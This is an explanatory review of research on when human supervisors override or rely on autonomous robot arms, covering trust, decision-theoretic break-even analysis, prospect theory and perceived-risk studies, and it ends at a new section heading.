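# When and why human supervisors override an autonomous robot arm

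## What does it mean to override a robot?

A manipulator is a robot arm that grasps and moves objects, either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile base. Some manipulators work autonomously while a human supervisor watches through cameras and can stop the arm and finish the task by remote control. The supervisor overrides the arm by stepping in unasked, and relies on it by letting it continue. Researchers in robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) investigate what leads supervisors to override or rely on the arm, and how often they choose well.

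In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had college students supervise a mobile robot in a simulated grocery aisle. The robot stops at a shelf, and its arm has to reach past an obstacle to collect a can. The supervisor has live views of the whole scene, the area around the gripper, and the view from the end of the arm, and can either let the arm try or use a joystick to collect the can. The attempt fails if the arm hits something or doesn't get the can safely into its bin. Each student made this choice dozens of times. In the paper's formal description, the supervisor interrupts before the arm begins its attempt, and so has to predict whether it will succeed, based on the obstacle and how earlier attempts went. Other experiments let the supervisor step in halfway through a movement, which is also an override.

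### Between the joystick and full autonomy

In direct teleoperation, a person controls the robot's motion throughout. A joystick or body sensors pick up the operator's commands, software translates them into robot motion, and images (sometimes forces too) are sent back to the operator. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop for humanoids, and it is much the same for an arm. Long distances and poor networks delay the commands and feedback or cause parts of them to be lost. At the other extreme, full autonomy, nobody is in the loop.

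Supervisory control lies between the two. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on controlling a remote robot. The robot only has to be able to reach some goals by itself, while the person sets intermediate goals, monitors and corrects.

Shared control is something else, though people often confuse the two. In shared control, person and robot both contribute to the motion during the same task. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, write it as a blend. Let U be the user's input and P the robot's policy, meaning the rule by which it picks its next motion. The command that reaches the arm is then

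(1 − α)U + αP

where α can change with the situation. At α = 0 the person is teleoperating, at α = 1 the robot is on its own, and anything in between is shared. In these terms an override is a jump from 1 to 0.

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank called that jump "trading", according to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). They used the term for a human and a computer that work on the same task at different times, and "sharing" for when they work on it at the same time. Watching an arm and then taking over is therefore trading. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists say "shared control" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the person matters. The definition that Abbink and colleagues propose explicitly excludes cases where the person drops out of the loop and returns later. Usage of "supervisory control"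 also varies, and the slides for *Introduction to AI Robotics* (Murphy, 2019) use it as the umbrella term for manual, traded, shared and autonomous schemes. Because experiments on overrides appear under several names, the safest test is to check who is moving the arm at a given moment.

A supervisor who trades control needs time to re-engage with the task, and Abbink and colleagues recommend trading only where that time is available. A supervisor who shares control can still find it hard to judge the robot. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's eight student participants said that once they had seen the robot go wrong, they distrusted the mode that took control early, and that they couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was right.

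### Overrides and requests for help

A supervisor can also take control because the robot stops by itself and asks for help. Researchers learn much less about the supervisor from these takeovers than from overrides, which reflect the supervisor's own judgement that the attempt would go badly. The grocery robot asked for help on a random 10% of easy trials and 33% of obstructed ones. In the model that Mangalindan and colleagues fitted to their data, the supervisor takes over after such a request with probability 1, regardless of their trust in the robot. If a log doesn't separate the two kinds of takeover, a robot that asks for help more often could look less trusted.

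People seem to prefer not having to judge when a robot needs help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked vehicle, not an arm, as it explored tunnels. Most said afterwards that they would rather the robot asked for help than have to notice trouble themselves. This preference was strongest among novices, although the effect of expertise was not statistically significant.

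### Four possible outcomes

Each autonomous attempt falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the supervisor overrode the robot and whether the robot would have succeeded if left alone.

| | The robot would have succeeded | The robot would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor relied** | Sound reliance: the arm does the job and the person spends no effort | Missed failure: the person could have prevented the failure but let it happen |
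| **The supervisor overrode** | Needless override: the person does work that the arm could have done | Warranted override: the person steps in ahead of a real failure |

The table simplifies a little. Some failures happen too fast for anyone to stop, and it would be unfair to count those as missed overrides. A warranted override can still end badly if the supervisor then drops the can. Needless overrides also vary a lot in how much harm they do. Most only waste a minute of someone's time, but the supervisor can also knock over a jar that the arm would have cleared. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), which used short stories about cars with one human and one machine driver, separates a "missed intervention" from a "bad intervention". In the first, the driver who could take over fails to swerve into an empty lane and a pedestrian dies, while in the second the swerve itself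 kills the pedestrian.

The two error cells correspond to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is its neglect or underuse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, note that research has often found operators doing both. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each from outside robotics. In the misuse case, a missed failure, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The example of disuse is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

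Misuse and disuse, though, describe how someone uses a machine, while a single cell of the table describes how one attempt turned out. A supervisor who takes over because a glass jar might fall may be choosing sensibly even if the arm would have managed, since the choice depends on the odds and on how bad each outcome would be. One needless override may therefore be bad luck, but a steady run of them when the odds don't justify taking over is disuse.

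### Trust, reliance and perceived risk

The usual explanation for overrides is that people don't trust the robot. This is reasonable, but it is circular if "trust" just means "not overriding".

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances permit. In their account, trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. A supervisor may distrust the arm but leave it running because she is busy with something else or doubts that she would do any better with the joystick. Another may trust the arm and still take over.

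Lee and See use "calibration" for how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse. They add that trust may be too coarse even where it is about right on average. It has poor resolution if it barely changes when the machine's ability changes a great deal, and low specificity if the person trusts "the robot" as a whole, without separating what it does well from what it does badly. A supervisor with good specificity would let the arm collect cans from an open shelf but keep a hand near the joystick when something is in the way.

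Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they ask people to rate it or infer it from what people do. Mangalindan and colleagues did both. Their model treats trust as a hidden state, high or low, and estimates it from the sequence of overrides, task difficulties and results. They compared this estimate with a rating from 0 to 10 that participants gave each time the robot had cleared a shelf, and the median estimate rose with the rating. This partly guards against circular reasoning, in which researchers infer trust from overrides and then use it to explain them. But no participant gave a rating below 3, so the comparison provides little evidence about people who really distrust the robot.

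Perceived risk is narrower than trust. It is the supervisor's estimate of how likely this attempt is to fail, combined with how bad the failure would be. Putting an obstacle in front of the can, or swapping the can for something breakable, raises perceived risk without changing the supervisor's trust in the robot. The concepts overlap because Lee and See's definition of trust includes uncertainty and vulnerability. Parasuraman and Riley nonetheless list trust, risk and mental workload as separate influences on whether people use automation, and warn that this behaviour is hard to predict because such factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

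### The outcome that nobody sees

Two of the four cells are easy to fill in by watching, because when the supervisor relies on the robot, the attempt runs to its end. A missed failure, for example, leaves a can on the floor. An override ends the autonomous attempt, so what the robot would have done remains unknown. The can ends up in the bin whether or not the override was needed.

Overrides distort even simple statistics. If an arm would fail on 25 of 100 attempts, and a supervisor overrides 20 of them, including 15 that would have failed, the remaining 80 attempts contain 10 failures. The arm then appears to succeed 87.5% of the time, although its real rate is 75%. The supervisor can't tell whether an override was needed either, because it stops the attempt before the outcome is known. Mangalindan and colleagues assume that the supervisor must have expected a failure, so their model records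 every override as a "faulty" experience with the robot. This may accurately describe what the supervisor believed, but it means that interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded gets the same label as a collision.

One remedy is to set the robot's success rate beforehand. In the grocery task, the arm succeeds with probability 0.97 when the path is clear and 0.75 when an obstacle blocks it, so on average 75 of every 100 overrides of obstructed attempts are needless. But for a given level of difficulty, chance alone determines whether an attempt succeeds, so a supervisor who interrupts before the attempt can't pick out the failures by looking harder. The design therefore works well for measuring how willing people are to override, but it can't measure how well they spot trouble.

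Replaying recorded runs makes it easier to assess an individual decision to intervene. Jiang and colleagues recorded the tunnel robot's runs in advance, so every participant saw the same behaviour until they intervened. Participants could intervene once per run by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to, which stopped the simulation. The researchers later ran it forward from the waypoint and compared the area the robot explored with what it covered alone. The robot covered more ground after interventions by intermediate and experienced participants than it did alone, while interventions by novices made no significant difference. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone. One experienced participant commented on another run that, with more patience, they might have seen the robot recover by itself. These results call for some caution because only five participants counted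 as experienced, and the reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised simulated robot arms that were still learning three tasks. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference value function to score actions. An action that should lead to success in n steps scores roughly γⁿ, with γ slightly below 1, so faster routes to success score higher. For each correction, they compared the person's action with the one the robot had proposed at the same instant. The person's action scored higher in 51.8–69.9% of corrections.

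Some of those overrides may have been justified. The score covers only a single action, and a robot can make a decent move during an attempt that is failing. The reference is a trained model that tends to do the task in a particular way, so a person who grasps the object from the other side may get a poor score for a workable plan. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that the human correction is always the better move.

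Running the same scene twice, with and without a supervisor, is a cruder method but covers whole attempts. *Body and Soul* (2026) did this with an AI model, Astra, as the supervisor, so its results aren't direct evidence about people. The supervised robot failed 11 tasks that it had completed alone, and Astra had intervened in all 11. In three, the corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then held the gripper closed, preventing a second try. In another, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn. Supervision also turned many failures into successes, including 24 of the 50 failures that came from poor execution. But two runs of a scene are never quite identical, so a success in one doesn't prove that the interrupted run would have succeeded too.

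None of these methods is readily available once a physical arm is at work in a warehouse or a kitchen, which leaves careful record-keeping. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that logs separate the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed stretches of an episode and record what triggered the takeover, what the robot proposed to do and what it did. An episode that the robot finishes by itself after a takeover should still count as assisted. The survey also warns against reading a falling number of interventions as progress, because the number also falls when supervisors let more failures through.

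## When is an override worth making?

Whether a supervisor should override an attempt depends on how likely the arm is to succeed and on what each outcome is worth. Let S be the value of a success by the arm, F the value of a failure and O the value of an override, and let p be the probability that the arm succeeds. Relying earns pS + (1 − p)F on average, so the supervisor does better to rely when

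pS + (1 − p)F > O

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability

p* = (O − F) / (S − F)

The supervisor should rely on the arm when p is above p* and override it when p is below. If an override is worth less than a success, p* moves closer to 1 as failures get worse. It falls as the penalty for overriding grows. On average, relying earns (p − p*)(S − F) points more than overriding, a negative number when p is below p*. A wrong choice therefore loses few points when p is close to p*, unless S and F are very far apart.

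### Cans, bottles and a wine glass

Mangalindan and colleagues told the students who supervised the grocery robot to maximise a score. A can that the arm collected by itself earned 3 points, a request for help earned 1, an override earned 0, and a failed attempt lost 4. The researchers set the override score at zero so that people would interrupt only when they expected a failure. Overriding and letting the arm continue have the same expected score when the arm's probability of success is 4/7, or about 0.57.

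In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a person and a robot arm clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm moves towards an object, the person either lets it carry on or picks up the object instead. The payoffs depend on the object, but a success by the arm always scores higher than an intervention because it saves the person effort. Dropping a sealed bottle carries no penalty, since the person can pick it up, but dropped fish spills on the floor and a dropped glass breaks.

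| Object | Arm succeeds (S) | Arm fails (F) | Override (O) | Break-even p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can on a grocery shelf | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Water bottle | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | +2 | −4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Wine glass | +3 | −9 | 0 | 0.75 |

For the bottle, relying on the arm is never worse than overriding it, even if the arm drops most bottles. Success with the glass earns more than success with the fish, but the arm must be more reliable with the glass to justify relying on it. When an override is worth zero, only the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain matters in setting how reliable the arm must be. That ratio is 3 to 1 for the glass and 2 to 1 for the fish.

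In the two experiments that tested this robot with people, the arm never dropped anything, so every intervention on the glass forfeited 3 points. The participants who intervened did not necessarily reason badly, because they knew the payoffs but had to guess the success rate. Someone who thought the arm had a 70% chance of succeeding with the glass was right, on that estimate, to intervene.

People also don't switch cleanly from one choice to the other at break-even. Chen and colleagues model the choice as partly random. If V is the expected value of relying, the probability that the person lets the arm carry on is

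1 / (1 + e^(−V))

At break-even, V is zero and the person is equally likely to intervene or let the arm continue. If a person thinks the arm has a 90% chance of succeeding with the glass, V is 1.8, and the model predicts that they let it continue in about 86% of attempts and intervene in the rest.

### Overriding every hard attempt

Relying on the grocery arm earns an average of 0.97 × 3 − 0.03 × 4 = 2.79 points on an easy attempt, where the path to the can is clear, and 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on a hard one, where an obstacle is in the way. The obstacle makes a failure about eight times as likely, but the success rate of 0.75 is still well above the break-even rate of 0.57.

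A supervisor who overrode every hard attempt would earn nothing from them, giving up 1.25 points each time. The students overrode 18.48% of the hard attempts and 0.6% of the easy ones. Mangalindan and colleagues calculate that a hard attempt is worth 1.02 points on average at that rate, so the team lost 0.23 points per hard attempt to overrides. Overriding every hard attempt would be worthwhile only if a failure lost the team more than 9 points, which is the penalty for the broken wine glass.

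### When a warning sign helps

The calculation changes if the supervisor can tell a bad attempt from a good one. Here is an invented example. Suppose that a warning sign, such as the gripper coming in at an odd angle, appears in 80% of the hard attempts that are going to fail and in 20% of those that are going to succeed. Out of 100 hard attempts, 75 would succeed and 25 would fail, and they divide like this:

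| | Would succeed | Would fail | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign appears** | 15 | 20 | 0.43 |
| **No sign** | 60 | 5 | 0.92 |

After the sign, the probability of success is 15/35, or 0.43. That is below break-even, so the supervisor should override when she sees the sign and rely on the arm otherwise. This policy earns 60 × 3 − 5 × 4 = 160 points over the 100 attempts, or 1.60 per attempt, compared with 1.25 for always relying on the arm. A supervisor with perfect foresight would earn 2.25 per attempt.

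Fifteen of the 35 overrides in this example are needless, but the supervisor's policy is still the best one available to her. It would therefore be a mistake to judge a supervisor by the share of her overrides that turn out to be needless.

The same sign would not justify an override on an open shelf. Easy attempts fail so rarely that the arm would still succeed 89% of the time after the sign appeared. With the grocery payoffs, a sign justifies overriding a hard attempt only if it is more than 2.25 times as common in failing attempts as in successful ones. For an easy attempt, it has to be more than 24 times as common. A supervisor who reacts to an odd-looking grasp the same way everywhere will override too many easy attempts.

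Two supervisors can fall short of 1.60 for different reasons. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a way to separate these reasons for people who receive advice from an AI system, and it carries over to robots fairly easily. Their baseline is the score from the better of two fixed rules, always following the AI or always following the human. Here the better rule is always relying on the robot, which earns 1.25. Their benchmark is the score of someone who makes the best use of the information in each case, which here is 1.60.

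A supervisor who never overrides loses the 0.35 points between the two. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss, because it comes from relying too much or too little overall. A supervisor who overrides 35 attempts in 100, which is the right number, but picks them at random earns only 0.81 points per attempt, which is worse than never overriding. Her whole loss is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell which attempts to override. Telling her to trust the robot more, or to trust it less, wouldn't fix that, but a better camera view might help. Guo and colleagues note that people advised by an AI often do worse than the AI alone. As in her case, this can happen even when the overall level of reliance is right.

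In the grocery experiment, the baseline and the benchmark were the same because difficulty was the only clue, and relying on the robot was the better choice at both levels of difficulty.

### What the points leave out

Both scoring schemes give an override zero points however it turns out. This is a fair simplification in the table-clearing task, since the person picks up the glass by hand. The grocery supervisor has to steer an arm with a joystick and could hit the shelf herself, but she would still score the same as if she had put the can safely in the bin.

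Effort and errors can both go into O. Let q be the probability that the supervisor succeeds by teleoperation and c the cost of her effort, and assume that success and failure are worth the same whoever causes them. Then O = qS + (1 − q)F − c, and the break-even probability becomes

p* = q − c / (S − F)

An override is worth making only if the supervisor is better than the arm by enough to justify her effort. With the grocery payoffs and an effort penalty of 1 point, her chance of success must exceed the arm's by more than 1/7, or about 0.14. The original score of zero would fit a supervisor who never fails and whose effort penalty is 3 points, the full value of a can.

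Real supervisors fail, and novices fail often. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), six people with little teleoperation experience used a real arm to rescue interrupted laboratory tasks. One task was to move a glass vial from one snug holder to another. They succeeded in 71% of trials when a single knob controlled all movement and in 86% when separate keys handled two of the rotations, a difference of about two trials out of 14. If people did equally well at the grocery shelf, the break-even would be about 0.57 with the first controller and 0.72 with the second, so it would still be better not to override an arm that succeeds 75% of the time.

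Whether an override is worth making can also depend on the operator's skill. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) reports success rates for inserting gears with a remotely controlled robot hand of 28–44% for novices and 80–90% for experienced operators, depending on the control method. With the same payoffs and penalty for effort as before, the break-even is 0.30 for a novice using the better method and 0.76 for an experienced operator. Practice can close such gaps quickly, at least on simple tasks. When Wu and colleagues asked eight people to line up the arm's camera with a marker, fewer than half of the first two runs succeeded, but all eight people succeeded on the sixth.

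Even experienced people sometimes fail, although a fixed score for overrides assumes they always succeed. In *Sampling-Based Grasp and Collision Prediction for Assisted Teleoperation* (Manschitz, Gueler and colleagues, 2025), six people who had used the robot before moved 77 of 84 objects without computer assistance. Two of their 12 trials failed, one because a collision triggered an emergency stop and the other because the operator steered the arm into joint limits from which it couldn't recover. On Teegavarapu and colleagues' three simulated tasks, people and the fully trained robot both succeeded roughly 70–80% of the time. When the person and the robot are equally good, an override doesn't improve the success rate on average, but it still takes effort.

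A failed override may be less harmful than a failed autonomous attempt if the software limits the damage. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a system that stops safely and informs the operator when a teleoperated recovery fails. The system's 95% success rate comes from a single operator, so it is weak evidence of how well other people would do.

Effort is harder to convert into points. In the marker task, successful runs took 77 seconds on average before participants had seen a recommended path and about 40 seconds afterwards, but a minute matters more to a supervisor who is also watching three other robots. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, recommends reporting how often people intervene alongside how often the task succeeds. Keeping the two figures separate avoids deciding how many minutes of work a can is worth, but someone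 still has to decide that to say which of two supervisors did better.

Another option is to score an intervention by what it achieves, so that a clumsy rescue no longer counts the same as a good one. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) did this for a mobile robot exploring tunnels in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. They gave a requested intervention between 6 and 11 points if the robot then covered new ground, and took away 1 point if it didn't.

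If an override always earns zero, a severe enough failure justifies taking over from almost any arm. When a failure loses 100 points, the break-even rises to 0.971, and even the easy grocery attempts fall just short. But this assumes that the person never causes the same damage. If she can, making F worse shrinks c/(S − F) towards zero, and p* approaches q. Effort then stops mattering, and the choice depends on who is less likely to cause the damage. A novice who takes over to protect a valuable glass may make it more likely to break.

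Using expected values also assumes that later gains can make up for losses. Under this scoring, three successes with the wine glass cancel out one breakage. That is reasonable for a restaurant with plenty of glasses, but not for a laboratory that has spilled its only sample. Wu and colleagues also mention damage to equipment and danger to people, and it is hard to see how successful vial transfers could make up for an injury.

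Neither score includes blame. A supervisor who lets the arm continue may have to explain why she didn't stop it if it breaks something, whereas a needless override usually goes unnoticed. If she counts the blame for a missed failure as another 3 points lost, her break-even at the grocery shelf rises from 0.57 to 0.70. The increase is smaller if she would also be blamed for a crash while she was steering with the joystick.

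The students in the grocery experiment had little of this to worry about, since they received $15 for taking part in a simulation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they set their payoffs by hand and that payoffs may be hard to specify in practice. A supervisor at work who seems to override too often may be considering bad consequences that whoever set the payoffs left out.

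## How does perceived risk drive overrides?

Perceived risk combines the likelihood and severity of failure, and an experiment can change one without the other. In the grocery aisle, Mangalindan and colleagues changed only the likelihood, since the consequences of failure were the same with or without an obstacle. The students overrode attempts far more often when there was an obstacle. Severity is harder to isolate, because an object that is worse to drop may also look easier to drop.

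### Bottles, fish and a wine glass

The table-clearing task mainly varies severity, because the penalty for a drop depends on the object. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, first ran it online with 81 people, who were paid $1 each, and kept the data from 76. The robot never failed in this version, but the participants didn't know that. The expanded version of the study had usable data from 222 of 231 recruits and added a session in which the robot was likely to fail.

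Participants saw the payoffs, then rated how predictable the robot was, how much they could count on it, how well it would cope with similar situations and how much they trusted it overall. The trust score was the average of these four ratings, from 1 to 7. Participants then watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, watched the result and rated the robot again, repeating these steps until the table was clear. The order of the objects varied, so some people faced the glass first and others last.

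In a model that Chen and colleagues fitted to people's choices, overrides were most common for the glass and least common for the bottles. They became rarer as trust rose, and the drop was steepest for the glass, especially at the top of the trust scale. People behaved much the same way when the team later tested its robot. They left the bottles to the arm even when they trusted it little, but took the glass themselves unless their trust was higher.

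Neither pattern isolates a cause. The researchers measured trust but didn't manipulate it, so people who gave high ratings may simply have been more relaxed about losing points. The objects also differed in more than the penalty. A success with the glass earned more than a success with a bottle, and participants may have thought the robot hand was more likely to drop a wine glass.

### From trust to a choice

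The model has two steps. In the first, trust determines the chance of success that the person believes in. If θ is the trust score, the believed chance is

b = 1 / (1 + e^(−(γθ + η)))

where γ is how strongly trust affects the belief and η sets its starting level. Both have separate values for each object, so the same person can expect the arm to manage a bottle and drop a glass.

The second step is the choice rule from the previous section, with b as the probability of success, so that V = bS + (1 − b)F. The payoffs then give these chances of staying put:

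| Believed chance of success (b) | Water bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 71% | 80% | 86% |

As the believed chance of success, b, rises from 0.60 to 0.90, the chance of an override falls by about 72 percentage points for the glass and by less than 7 for a bottle. The drop is larger for the glass because each 0.1 increase in b raises the expected payoff of not overriding by 0.1 × (S − F), which is 1.2 points for the glass and 0.1 for the bottle. Even if trust raised people's confidence equally for every object, the model would predict the largest drop in overrides for the glass.

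### Does trust improve the prediction?

Chen and colleagues compared this model with a simpler one that leaves out trust and treats b as a constant for each object. They measured fit by log-likelihood, where a value closer to zero means the model gave the observed choices a higher probability. In the 76-person sample, the log-likelihood was −156.40 for the simpler model and −153.37 for the trust model. They took the difference as support for including trust.

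The support for the trust model is thin. It needs two parameters per object, or six in all, while the simpler model needs three. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard way to compare models of different complexity, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter. The trust model's log-likelihood is 3.03 units higher, but its penalty is 3, so the two models are about tied. The trust model would do worse if the comparison also counted the parameter for noise in the trust ratings. This calculation is only approximate, because AIC assumes best-fitting parameter values and independent choices, and each person here made five choices. Chen and colleagues attribute the low likelihoods of both models to large differences between people.

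The bottle column of the table shows a more basic problem with the model. Staying put can never lose points on a bottle, so V lies between 0 and 1, and even a person who is certain the robot will succeed overrides with probability 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. The minimum is 12% for the fish and 5% for the glass. The model therefore predicts that people who are certain of success override most often on the object that matters least. This fits poorly with the finding that participants let the arm take bottles even when their trust was low.

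The model lacks a scale parameter, a number that multiplies V and sets how consistently people choose the better option. With a scale of 5, someone who thinks the arm has a 90% chance of succeeding with a bottle would override it about 1% of the time. Many models of choice include such a parameter. Leaving it out fixes the amount of randomness in people's choices in advance, so any error in that amount distorts the fitted beliefs.

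Differences in how people feel about losses also show up in the model as differences in belief. Suppose someone overrides the glass half the time. Under the model, she gives the arm a 75% chance of success and takes the points at face value. But she would also override half the time if she gave it a 90% chance and a lost point hurt three times as much as a gained point pleased her. Her choices on the glass can't distinguish these two cases, which call for different responses from the robot. Evidence that the arm rarely drops glasses might reassure her in the first case, but in the second she already believes that.

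### Do people weigh the odds as expected value requires?

Cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, allows for both kinds of departure from expected value. It gives a gain of R points a subjective value of R^α and a loss of L points a subjective value of −λL^β. When α and β are below 1, each further point matters less than the one before, and when λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are typically higher than the actual probability when it is small and lower when it is large.

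Suppose a supervisor facing the grocery payoffs weighs losses 2.25 times as much as gains but distorts nothing else. A failure then feels like −9 points, and the break-even probability of success rises from 0.57 to 9/12, or 0.75. That is the arm's success rate on obstructed shelves, so this supervisor would be indifferent between overriding and letting the arm continue on every hard attempt. Since the students let most hard attempts run, the typical student was probably less averse to losses than this, or thought the arm was better than it was. We can learn little from the easy attempts about whether supervisors exaggerate small probabilities, because a 3% chance of failure would have to feel like 43% before an override looked worthwhile.

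*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory with a robot arm that helped people stack cups. A stable tower always stood and earned 20 points. An unstable one took less effort and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time. The researchers told 50 online participants the rewards and showed them five videos of each tower. The unstable tower stood in only one of its videos. Most participants chose the stable tower. Ten people then built towers with a real arm and, after ten practice rounds, chose the stable tower in 75% of trials.

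Kwon and colleagues call choosing the stable tower suboptimal because it is worth 20 points, while the unstable tower is worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average. With a difference this small, very slight caution makes the stable tower preferable. Under prospect theory's formula for gains, with undistorted probabilities, any α below about 0.97 is enough. In the laboratory, bad luck during practice could also have led people to choose the stable tower, since someone who had tried the unstable one five times had a 33% chance of never seeing it stand.

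The prospect-theory model predicted the choices far better than a "noisily rational" model, in which people usually pick the option with the higher expected value but sometimes make mistakes. This result was almost inevitable, because the noisily rational model can never predict that a majority will choose the option with the lower expected value, and the prospect-theory model has several more parameters to adjust. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce.

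They also ran a survey that varied likelihood. Thirty people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light, with a $500 ticket if they ran the red and a fine for a late return if they stopped. Most chose to stop whether the light had a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red, even though stopping had the lower expected reward at 5%. When the expected rewards were far apart, participants chose the better option 93% of the time. Risk aversion therefore seems to matter most when the expected rewards are close, which is also when choosing the worse option loses the least. Participants may also have considered more than the fines when deciding whether to risk running a red light.

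*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a pilot study by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), varied likelihood more finely. Ten people held the handle of a robot that would either carry it forward to a target or push it sideways, and a screen showed the probability of a push, from 10% to 90%. Before each movement, they could relax or brace against the push. Bracing took effort because the push had 80% of the greatest force the person could hold for three seconds. The payoffs resemble those of an override, since bracing takes effort but secures the target whatever the robot does, while relaxing relies on the robot to reach it.

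Lin and colleagues sorted five participants into an "always-compensate" group and five into a group that traded effort against risk. Only two of the first five braced every time. Fitted curves suggest that when the chance of a push was just 10%, the other three braced on roughly 60–80% of movements, compared with 3–11% for the trade-off group. One member of the first group explained, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance".

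That need not be risk aversion. If success is worth 1, failure is worth −1 and the effort of bracing subtracts C, bracing has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a push exceeds C/2. Someone who puts C below 0.2 should therefore brace even when the chance of a push is 10%, and another participant said the effort was of no concern.

The trade-off group typically braced on fewer than 10% of movements when the chance of a push was 10%, and more than half of them braced on over 90% when it was 90%. These participants may have been choosing well, because there is no reason why bracing should match the frequency of pushes. A person who maximises expected value never braces when the chance of a push is below her threshold and always braces when it is above it. Lin and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as a distorted perception of probability, broadly in line with prospect theory.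 However, prospect theory usually describes the opposite distortion, in which people overweight small probabilities.

The pilot had only ten participants and the fits were unstable, so it can't show which account is right. The pushes also came in blocks of rising or falling probability, and some participants said they based their decisions on earlier trials. Still, the results raise the possibility that some supervisors would take over whatever the odds. Few of the students in the grocery study can have done this, because if even one in a hundred had overridden every attempt, the override rate on easy attempts would have been at least 1%, and it was 0.6%.

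Neither study measured supervisors' overrides. The cup stackers chose a tower to build themselves, and the people holding the handle were physically part of the movement. A supervisor at a screen has to interrupt the robot's attempt, which may feel like a bigger step.

### Measuring perceived risk directly

All of these studies infer perceived risk from choices or set it through the payoffs and the odds. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 21 people to rate the severity of the consequences for household tasks, such as watering plants or preparing a snack for a child with allergies. The more severe the rating, the more involved people wanted to be, and they ranked a fully autonomous robot last for the high-risk tasks. Because the same robots were on offer for each task, this is evidence about the effect of severity. However, the participants only imagined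 the robots, and the study measured how much control they wanted, not whether they would interrupt a robot.

Feeling in control may affect how much risk people accept. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) found in three experiments on automation in general that people took fewer risks with less reliable automation, partly because they felt less in control. If that carries over to robot arms, an unreliable arm could prompt overrides both by making failure more likely and by making the supervisor more cautious.

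*Enhancement of perceived body ownership in virtual reality-based teleoperation may backfire* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2021) measured perceived risk in teleoperation with three questions about danger and physical harm. Wearing a headset, 74 students fed material into a virtual metal press, once with robotic hands and once with human-like ones. The work felt riskier with the human-like hands, although the press was no more dangerous. Students also completed fewer tasks with them, averaging 7.7 in two minutes compared with 8.5 with the robotic hands. Those whose perceived risk rose more tended to complete fewer tasks and to be less willing to use the system again.

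The direction of that link is uncertain because the students rated the risk after working. An alarm sounded whenever the press trapped a hand, so failures could have raised the risk ratings, or perceived risk could have affected failures. The questions also mix likelihood with severity, and they concern harm to the respondent's own body. The students had no attempt by an autonomous system to override.

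Distance doesn't necessarily remove that bodily concern. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people who controlled robots remotely rated their own lack of safety at 2.21 out of 7 in a first experiment and 2.96 in a second. Both scores are on the safe side of the scale, and the rise was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The timing of the question may also matter, because a single rating at the end would miss an earlier peak in perceived risk. In *SRL Proxemics* (2026), people near wearable robot arms felt most at risk as the arms entered the space around the body, rather than during the task, and skin conductance followed the same pattern.

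Before a supervisor at a screen decides whether to let an attempt run, a researcher could ask her how likely it is to fail and how bad a failure would be. None of these studies paired such answers with overrides. Separate answers would help distinguish supervisors who expect the glass to fall from those who only dread it, though asking before every attempt might make both groups more cautious.

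## How does past experience with the robot matter?

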